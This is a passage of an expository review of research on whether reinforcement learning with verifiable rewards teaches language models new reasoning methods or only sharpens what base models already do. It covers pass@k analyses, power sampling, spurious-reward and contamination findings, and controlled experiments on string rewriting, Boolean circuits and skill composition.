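Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model exceed its base model's abilities. In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on "prolonged" reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue that it can. They say earlier experiments concentrated on mathematics, which base models had already been trained on heavily, and stopped before the model had explored much. They trained for longer and controlled how quickly the model's outputs became less varied. Pass@k rose markedly, even at large k, on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated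 puzzles and exercises that included tasks the base model was bad at.

Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on a more sceptical study. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, acknowledge the gains on Reasoning Gym, but argue that RLVR as usually practised mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find.

Part of their argument is theoretical. RLVR is on-policy, so it strengthens only what turns up in the model's own attempts, and a solution that the base model gives exactly zero probability can never become more likely. They prove that, even with unlimited attempts, the trained model therefore cannot solve any problem that the base model could not.

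The proof is sound, but its premise almost never holds, because a language model's last step, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite string therefore has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Given unlimited attempts, any base model would solve every solvable problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a threshold, suggesting, for example, 1 in 10,000. They argue that solutions with probabilities below the threshold are too rare for training to find in practice.

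For this version, they also prove an upper bound on how much probability a training step can give to such rare solutions. The bound contains the term √(2δ), where δ is how far the trained model may drift from its base, so once δ reaches 0.5 the bound is at least 1 and excludes nothing. Some training recipes set no limit on drift. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty on drift in their runs, and DeepSeek kept moving the reference point for measuring drift when training R1-Zero.

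A model can also learn to reach a rare solution indirectly. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, well below the threshold, and has a 1.5% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the model trains on shorter problems until it gets each step right 98% of the time, it solves the long problem in 36% of attempts, without having been rewarded for a problem of that length.

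The measured losses are stronger evidence than the theorem. Across mathematics, logic, factual questions and code, Wu and colleagues found that RLVR usually removed more correct solutions from a model's practical reach than it added. In some cases the trained model was less certain about individual tokens but produced fewer distinct final answers, so a trace that seems to explore more may not lead to new answers.

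### Reach and novelty

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts, which is enough for some purposes. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard 200 failed attempts to get one that passes, and might do better with the base model. Someone who wants one answer and can't check it is better off with the trained model. The number of attempts is only a rough measure of the compute used, because a long trace takes more than a short one.

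The comparison can't establish whether a trained model has learned a new method. In the 50-step example, training let the model solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly have missed in 1,024 attempts, but the solution used only steps the base model could already do. A trained model may also have learned a new method for a problem its base model can solve. The base model might find the answer by trying out cases and the trained model by algebra, and pass@k would count both as successes.

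The number of samples, k, also affects which account a result seems to support. If the base model catches up at k = 20, it could already solve the problem and needed better selection, which fits the orchestration account. Catching up at k = 1,000 on a hard problem is weaker evidence for that account, because the base model may have needed a long run of lucky choices, and a trained model that makes those choices reliably has learned something substantial. Researchers can't trace where a skill came from without knowing what the base model was pretrained on, and they don't know this for Qwen or LLaMA.

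### Sampling differently from the same model

If training mostly selects among solutions that already have high probability under the base model, a better sampling method might select them without that training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using a method they call power sampling. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so that likely answers became much more likely.

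Power sampling differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately. In an example similar to the paper's, a model can begin with X, which leads to one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, or with Y, which leads to two continuations with total probabilities of 0.3 each. Y is the more likely first token, at 0.6. Sharpening that single choice to the fourth power raises Y to about 84%. Power sampling sharpens whole answers, so it compares 0.4⁴ for X with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for Y and chooses X about 61% of the time. It can therefore favor a first token that is less likely overall but leads to one high-probability answer.

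The program approximates the result because listing all possible answers is impossible. It writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps either the new version or the old one according to a rule that favours the more likely text. It does this ten times per block, without using an answer key. On MATH-500, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

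Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. These are the percentages correct with one final answer per problem.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

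On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training, and lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of what looks like learned reasoning on this test therefore came from avoiding unlikely tokens. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large k, which GRPO lost. With a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, power sampling beat GRPO by almost 60 points on HumanEval, but GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training, so the margin is little evidence of how power sampling compares with successful training.

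The result holds up better on moderate problems than on hard ones. On benchmarks of similar difficulty, *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler for the same sharpened distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster and is at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's method on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The method solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% when the model always took the most likely next token. On 90 older problems, it did no better than ordinary sampling. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening helps when the right solution is already among the most likely ones, which is often not the case on hard problems.

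### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random, so that right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn one. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards depended on correctness.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so something else must explain the model's improvement. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. As a result, random increases and decreases don't cancel out, and patterns that are already common become more common. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its working as code, without running it, and answers written this way are more often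 correct. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the same treatment. That fits the explanation, since they may have no comparably useful habit to amplify, but it would also fit if Qwen's gains came from memorized benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark published after Qwen2.5's release, so the model had evidently seen much of MATH-500 during pretraining.

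*Reasoning or Memorization?* then tests Qwen on newly generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it worse. The paper concludes that random rewards merely help Qwen recall memorised answers. The contamination is well established, but this conclusion is less certain, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics not only in being new to the model but also in requiring exact calculation, and writing code without running it may help little with that.

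Later work has complicated both explanations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that it describes as free of contamination, and describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings. That suggests the prompt itself can call up useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats it as unresolved because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

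Contamination also matters for the sampling comparisons. A memorised solution counts towards a base model's coverage, and power sampling favours it because the model gives it a high probability. Results for Qwen on MATH-500 therefore probably overstate how much the base model can solve without memorisation. Memorisation explains the result for LLaMA-3.1-8B less well, since that model could complete the text of few MATH-500 problems but still overtook its trained version in Yue and colleagues' tests.

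## Experiments in which the pretraining data are fully known

When a Qwen or Llama model shows an apparently new method after reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell whether the model found the method by trial and error or learned it from its unpublished pretraining text. *Echo Chamber* (2025) calls reliance on such models a major confounder that leads to spurious conclusions about what they can do.

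Researchers can avoid the problem by pretraining their own models on text they have chosen or generated. These models have to be small, because pretraining is expensive. The models in *Echo Chamber* had 150 million and 1 billion weights and learned from known mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer collections. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others, which looks like selection among patterns the models had already learned. Training on easy problems, such as those in GSM8K, also improved results on the harder MATH collection and, to a lesser extent, on the AIME.

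Even when the pretraining text is known, it is hard to search for every form an idea might take, so some doubt remains about whether a model saw the idea in training. Other groups therefore used artificial problems, where a program can generate every training example and check every step of a solution.

### Rewriting strings on a budget

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more longer strings, and each of these strings contracts back to exactly one letter. Suppose that ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a. The string bae then becomes a in two steps:

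bae → bc → a

The pretraining text consisted of random chains of such steps, with no goal. Each line applied one rule, either an expansion or a contraction, so the text contained no lines like bae → a, which applies two rules at once.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model to contract a string back to the letter it came from. A program made each string by picking a letter and expanding it several times. The reward was 1 if the lines fitted together and the last one ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward program did not check whether each rewrite followed the grammar, so a rewrite that broke the grammar could still earn the reward if it led to the right letter.

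The model had to fit its whole solution into 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule per line fits at difficulty level 1, but is one line too long at level 2 and two lines too long at level 3. The levels go up to 5, but the model was trained only on levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the training problems at level 1.

An example from the paper's grammar shows how a model can save lines. The string jaocniqgda comes from the letter t, and getting back to t takes five single-rule lines:

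1. jaocn → c, which leaves ciqgda
2. iq → s, which leaves csgda
3. gd → j, which leaves csja
4. csj → k, which leaves ka
5. ka → t

The first three contractions don't depend on one another, so a model could make them all in one line, jaocniqgda → csja. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a parallel contraction. The last two have to happen in order, but a model could skip the intermediate string and write csja → t, which is a macro contraction, like bae → a. With both shortcuts, the solution takes two lines instead of five.

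Before reinforcement learning, the base model solved few of the over-budget problems, even with many attempts. The table gives the number of problems solved at least once, out of 16 at each level.

| Difficulty | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The base model missed some level 1 problems too, probably because pretraining had taught it to move aimlessly between strings rather than contract them to a single letter. It failed in all 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 5,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts each.

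They then classified every rewrite in the model's solutions. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single-rule contractions, and the model got better at these first. Macro contractions became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and grew steadily. The model discovered new macro rules fastest at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end, most of the macro contractions it wrote were shortcuts it had already used at earlier checkpoints.

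This is better evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model something new than a pass@k comparison on Qwen, because the pretraining text contained no compressed rewrites. But the hard levels are hard only because of the length limit, and the single-rule method would also solve them if it had a few more lines. Reinforcement learning taught the model a shorter way to reach answers that its existing rules could already reach in principle.

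### Why failed attempts matter

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and is then trained to reproduce only its successful attempts. They used the same problems and rewards as for GRPO. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off, while the GRPO model kept improving and overtook it. The gap was largest on the hardest problems.

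The imitating model tried plenty of shortcuts, but many were false. GRPO discourages false shortcuts because it also learns from failures. If two of four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A false rewrite that appears in one success and both failures then gets a net push of 1 − 2 = −1 and becomes rarer. Imitation copies the false rewrite along with the rest of the successful attempt. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so this difference comes from learning in small groups of attempts.

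### The order of steps in the pretraining text

The grammar also let Abdulsalam and colleagues change the pretraining text and repeat the experiment. They varied a weight that made contractions more likely whenever one was available. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a 25% chance at a weight of 1 and a 57% chance at a weight of 4, the value in the main experiment. A higher weight produced more contractions and longer runs of consecutive contractions.

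Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed shortcuts, while higher weights led to earlier and more frequent ones. To test whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control text with about as many contractions as at a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. The model trained on this text behaved much like the one with a weight of 1. Evidently, the model needed to have seen contractions follow one another as well as know the individual rules. Such sequences are a weak form of the procedure that reinforcement learning later compressed.

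This result fits poorly with a strict orchestration account because a macro contraction is a new step, even though the model builds it from old ones.

### Remembered strings or a procedure

The grammar experiment can't show whether the model learned a procedure for combining rules. Each macro contraction applies to one fixed string, so the model may have memorised bae → a as a single fact. This fact is more dependable than most heuristics, because the grammar guarantees it is correct wherever the string appears, but it doesn't help with any other string.

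Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Boolean circuits with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger. The model had to simplify a circuit, which is a list of gates that combine true-or-false values. Imitation training first taught it to remove one gate at a time, with arbitrary tokens in place of gate names such as XOR. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded correct final answers under a limit of 128 tokens.

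The model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four over-budget levels, respectively, within 16 attempts per circuit. Before that training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. A program checked every line with exact Boolean algebra, and none of the successes relied on a false step.

The variable names changed from one circuit to the next, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings. The table shows how often it correctly applied four kinds of shortcut that were absent from the imitation training.

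| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, the part in brackets always has the same value. For example, Y XOR Y is always false, so it can be dropped. In the fourth, the value of X AND Y varies, and the simplification depends on a different idea. The model seems to have learned to find a part with a constant value and remove it. This is a procedure in the sense that it works whatever the variables are called, but it works only on one family of structures. A model that had learned to simplify circuits in general would have simplified some of the last group.

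This experiment has less of the control that made the first one valuable, because nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen3-4B's training data contained about Boolean algebra. Once the model has learned how an unnamed gate behaves, it may be able to apply what it learned about XOR in earlier training. The model's failure to use the fourth shortcut is some evidence against this, because that shortcut is a standard textbook law that a model drawing freely on textbook material would probably have used.

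### Practice at the edge of a model's ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied both the pretraining text and the problems used for reinforcement learning. Their program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a word problem. If a zoo has 12 lions and 5 more elephants than lions, finding the total number of animals takes two operations, 12 + 5 = 17 and 12 + 17 = 29. The same calculation can appear in a story about schools or a film festival.

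They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, which rules out the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on the AIME. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Among longer problems, the base model could solve some with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 points, although the model had never trained on problems with more than 14. Practicing instead on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced little progress, because the model's attempts almost never earned a reward.

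Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the dispute over pass@k. In their view, base models catch up on standard mathematics and code because pretraining already covered those subjects heavily, while studies that report new abilities used tasks that pretraining had barely covered. They recommend practice problems that a model usually fails but can solve with more attempts.

Reinforcement learning also adds less when pretraining is too thorough. With reinforcement learning fixed on problems of 11 to 14 operations, performance on problems of 15 to 20 operations improved most, by more than 22 points, when the harder problems made up 20% of the pretraining text. The gain was smaller when they made up more. A large improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore reflect gaps in pretraining as much as the power of the method.

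### How much the model has to have seen

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a skill learned in one setting could transfer to another. The model first trained on problems of every length up to 20 operations in a common setting, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second, rare setting. It then practiced equally on both settings, at all lengths.

Practice failed to produce the skill in the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When it made up 1%, the trained model could solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations. The model had seen long calculations in one setting and only the basic vocabulary of the other, and it learned to combine them. This is the closest these experiments come to a procedure that works regardless of subject, though the subjects differ only in their nouns and phrasing.

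The 1% figure depends on the lengths of the pretraining examples. When those in the rare setting covered the full range of lengths, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if the model practised only in the common setting. A few complete solutions apparently helped more than many short ones. After pretraining with 1% of two-operation examples, the model also needed about 10% of its practice problems to be in the rare setting before it improved much there.

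Developers can also fill gaps with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text from a narrower selection. Zhang and colleagues used worked problems with 11 to 14 operations for most of this stage and compared the combination with reinforcement learning alone at equal total compute. The combination scored 10.8% higher on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a large share was better for longer problems. With larger compute budgets, however, reinforcement learning alone achieved the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, so the benefit of mid-training may partly be that it reaches similar performance with less compute.

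### A combination that training never found

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a similar design but came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They pretrained transformers with about 45 million weights on two operations. Traversal replaces every character according to a fixed table, and shift moves the first character to the end. In one of their examples, traversal turns TSKE3 into 4EUOT, and a shift then produces EUOT4.

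Some models were pretrained only on problems that used the same operation twice. They scored 0% on problems that combined traversal with shift, even after GRPO training on those combined problems. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples combined the two operations, accuracy rose to 75% before GRPO. GRPO then added up to 6 percentage points for one order of the operations and up to 10 for the other.

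Other tests gave similar results. Models pretrained on one and two traversals stayed at 0% on three, and models that had never seen an alternative set of characters couldn't learn to use it. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO brings no improvement on a kind of task that was absent from pretraining, but one of their results is an exception. Models pretrained on two and three traversals scored 0% on problems with only one, and training on such problems raised their score to 6%. Every longer solution already included the single traversal, so training could extract it.

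Ni and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and staying close to the base model, then

success after training = aQ ÷ (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

Here Q is the base model's chance of success, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. If Q is zero, the result is zero, but for any other value the formula allows far more improvement than their conclusion suggests. With β at 0.05, a is about 485 million, and the success rate on a problem that the base model solves once in a billion attempts would rise to 33%. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar experiment, β was 0.001, so a has more than 400 digits. The penalty is therefore not the main obstacle. A real training run never gets near this optimum for such a problem because it would first have to find the one success in a billion.

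### A first success to build on

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the rewrite grammar, the base model could already solve some of the practice problems, and its pretraining text contained many examples of rules applied in sequence. It could therefore earn rewards from the start, and shortcuts could develop from solutions that already worked. Zhang and colleagues' models had the same advantage on problems with 11 to 14 operations but not on those with 17 to 20. Ni and colleagues' models never solved a combined problem, so all attempts in each group received the same reward and GRPO provided no learning signal.

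Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this explanation more directly, but used existing small models and so controlled only their later training. Qu taught the models two operations separately, rotating a string of five digits and adding three to the string's first digit, then gave some of the models a few examples that combined the two. These are the shares of attempts at new combined problems that Qwen3-1.7B got right.

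| Teaching before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The first model carried out each operation almost perfectly by itself, but it could not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. A Gemma model with the same preparation improved from 0% to 48% on average. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, the Gemma model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes seem to have been enough for it to start improving.

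Models that had never learned the second operation separately still made some progress when they saw 300 combined examples. They used the operation correctly within whole solutions but almost always failed when asked to do it alone. Their skill depended on the context in which they had learned it, as the chained-heuristics account would predict.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that reinforcement learning is also good at teaching a model to choose between methods it already has. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, working backwards from the result, or using either method at random. Each puzzle suited one of the two methods. After reinforcement learning, the one-method models scored about 50% to 60% on harder puzzles, while the two-method model scored at least 95% because it had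 learned which method to use when. The two-method model also became more accurate at using each method on the puzzles it suited, but it did not develop a third method.

These results place reinforcement learning between inventing new procedures and selecting among ones the model already has. It can compress familiar sequences of steps into new single steps, extend a method to longer problems, and carry it into a setting the model has had little exposure to. It stops producing gains when the model lacks an essential part of the method or never combines the parts correctly.

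### From small models to large ones

The thresholds in these experiments probably don't carry over to commercial models. One percent of Zhang and colleagues' pretraining text is about 100 million tokens, which would be 0.001% of the text for a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, 2.5% of the examples is more than 1.6 million. Qu needed only a few hundred examples, because the models had already learned a great deal and the examples came just before reinforcement learning. Nobody has established whether the share or the absolute amount matters more.

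Large models' training data also contains many examples of people combining steps, so these models are less likely than Ni and colleagues' transformers to lack any example of a particular combination. They would more often be in the position of the Gemma model, with rare successes that training can reinforce. In a specialised field with little published work, they may not have even rare successes. The parts are also harder to identify, since a proof can be divided into steps in many ways, whereas a string rewrite has an exact list of rules. Qu has not yet shown that measuring the parts predicts the outcome better than measuring how often the model already succeeds.

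The rewrite-grammar experiment and DeepSeek's R1-Zero differ most clearly in the length of their solutions. In the grammar experiment, a tight length limit forced the model to shorten its work, and it formed new steps as a result. R1-Zero had a much looser limit, and its traces grew longer with training. A large model may also form compressed steps inside a long trace, but the grammar experiment gives no direct evidence that this happens without a tight limit.

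## Whether trained models combine skills and find new methods

Researchers can also take an existing language model, train it on a few chosen skills with reinforcement learning, and test it on problems that need a new combination of those skills or a different method. Although they can't see all of the model's pretraining data, they can use real mathematics and programming, and they know exactly what the training rewarded.

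### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 math problem generators for *OMEGA*, each producing one type of problem at adjustable difficulty. They distinguish three ways a test can go beyond the training problems, drawing on Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

The first, exploratory generalization, tests a model on harder instances of the same problem. For example, a model that has practised counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon has to do the same for a 12-sided polygon.

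The second, compositional generalization, requires the model to combine skills it practised separately. For example, the model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, in other problems, the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

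The third type, transformative generalization, requires a new method. The model practices on equations like −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, which it solves by listing the possible rational roots and trying them. The roots here are 5, 3 and −4/9. It then has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, where none of the possible rational roots (±1, ±2 and ±4) works. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with t⁵ = 8 as one solution, so x is about 0.196.

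Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Training on the two easiest levels often improved accuracy on the next level. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points on the levels used in training and 53 points on the harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. When the model trained on greatest common divisor problems up to level 4, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%.

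Gains on separate skills rarely carried over to problems that combined them. Practice raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on most combined tests rose by about 6 points or less. It did not improve on the test that combined common divisors and polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

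Accuracy stayed near zero on most of the new-method tests. It rose 10 points on one test, but the traces showed that the model was still using the old method, on variants simple enough for that method to work. On a matrix-rank test, the model solved 70% of the new-method problems before training. Training on ordinary rank problems raised its accuracy on those problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the new-method problems by 30 points.

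In the polynomial example, the shared factor x² + 1 has no real roots, so a model that compared the real roots of both polynomials would find nothing in common. It has to factor both completely, or realise that the repeated division used for whole numbers also works for polynomials. Sun, Hu and colleagues deliberately chose combinations that a model can't solve by applying two skills in turn, so the poor results on these tests are weak evidence of how models handle simpler combinations.

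### Combining parts of a program

Three months later, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar experiment on programming, with a much better result for combined skills. The model had to write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygonal container will be at a given time. It practised six variations separately, including a rotating container, a moving container, gravity and several balls, with 1,000 problems for each. It earned a reward only if its program passed every test.

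Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved almost none of the problems that combined two variations, such as a moving container with gravity. After 300 training steps, it solved 60% to 70% of them, although its training included no such combinations. It also solved 50% to 75% of problems one difficulty level above those it trained on, but less than 10% at the hardest level. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with what the paper calls qualitatively new dynamics, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

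Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute the difference from OMEGA to how the skills combine. In programs, the skills combine structurally, since a model can put the code for gravity next to the code for a moving container. The mathematics problems require a strategic combination, in which the model has to invent a step that connects the two skills.

This explanation is plausible, but the gain may not reflect a better ability to combine skills. Before training, the model was also poor at most of the separate variations, and it couldn't succeed at a combination while it got the parts wrong. Its pretraining text probably included a lot of code that joins separate parts into one program. The model may therefore have already been able to combine parts, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to get each part right.

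The failure on new dynamics is also hard to interpret, because a correct simulator should be able to handle a ball that bounces straight up and down without a new method. The model's programs may have been less general than their scores on the other tests suggest, or small numerical errors may have built up.

### Practice on combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of combination, where one step's output is the next step's input. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_15 reverses a string and func_16 repeats its first letter, then func_16(func_15(abc)) is func_16(cba), or ccba.

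The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions separately. The model saw the definitions while it produced worked solutions, then trained on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function name meant. In a second stage, it practised with some of the functions, and they tested it on combinations of the others. The table shows the percentage of these combinations it got right.

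| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | Under 25 | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | Under 3 |
| GRPO on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The first model got about 90% of single functions right. If it had applied two functions in turn with that accuracy, it would have got about 81% of pairs right. It scored lower, so it also had trouble combining functions. Training on pairs with GRPO corrected much of this problem. Accuracy on four functions also rose, from 1% to 15%, although the model had never been trained on more than two together.

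Even so, the trained model falls short of a fully general procedure. If the errors on each function were independent, a score of 64% on pairs would mean about 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but the actual scores were much lower. After training, 55% of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong, perhaps because nested functions produce stranger strings than those in the first stage.

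The skill also carried over to a second task, Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations, but had practised composition only on strings, solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. The skill transferred only if the model already had Countdown's basic skills. Practising on strings seems to have taught the model, in part, a general habit of working through nested steps, rather than only a collection of string heuristics.

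Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's models failed to combine skills because their training never rewarded combination. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball model combined skills without such rewards. Success must also depend on the kind of combination and the model's experience with it before reinforcement learning.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. They taught a model two kinds of algebra problem, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, where each problem required the previous answer. The model improved on these chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included worked chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve each kind of problem separately. The starting point may explain the difference, because Yuan and colleagues began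 with pairs, some of which their model could already solve, while a model that starts with three or more parts may never get a reward.

### Why practising the parts is often not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares practice on parts with practice on combinations more systematically. Its problems involve data structures, the standard ways programs organise data. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might then ask it to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

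One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single steps and another on sequences, for the same number of training steps. The first copy often improved on single steps but improved little on sequences. The second improved substantially on sequences and usually matched the first on single steps. The gap between them on sequences was wider when the sequences switched between insertions and deletions. OLMo and Llama models showed the same pattern on those mixed sequences.

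The second copy had more practice per problem because a sequence contains several operations. This extra practice can't explain the results for segment trees, which a program builds by working out several branches and then merging them. Both copies and the untrained model were nearly perfect on the single steps. On whole trees, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply.

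He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an upper bound on the chance of failure:

chance of failing a sequence ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on the single-step training problems, and C measures how poorly those problems cover the situations that come up in a sequence. C is the largest value, across all situations, of the expected number of times a situation comes up in a sequence divided by its share of the training problems.

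Suppose ε is 1% and the sequence has 30 steps. If single-step training covers every situation in the right proportion, C is 30, and the chance of failure is at most 30%. But if some situation makes up 10% of the steps in a sequence and only 1% of the training problems, it comes up three times per sequence on average, and C is at least 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. The bound is then above 1 and guarantees nothing, because the model's few errors could all fall in that situation. The model won't necessarily fail, but it could be almost perfect on single steps and still be unreliable on full sequences.

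Conversely, if a model can't recover from a mistake, it has to get the first step right to get the sequence right. Good performance on sequences therefore limits its error on the kinds of single step that begin them.

He and colleagues also tested whether practice on sequences helped with tasks that needed skills the model hadn't practised. Some tasks involved points with several coordinates, and others described a familiar data structure as a story about medical appointments or travel between galaxies. Performance improved only modestly. The story problems are particularly informative because they mainly required the model to recognise a familiar structure described in ordinary language.

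### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

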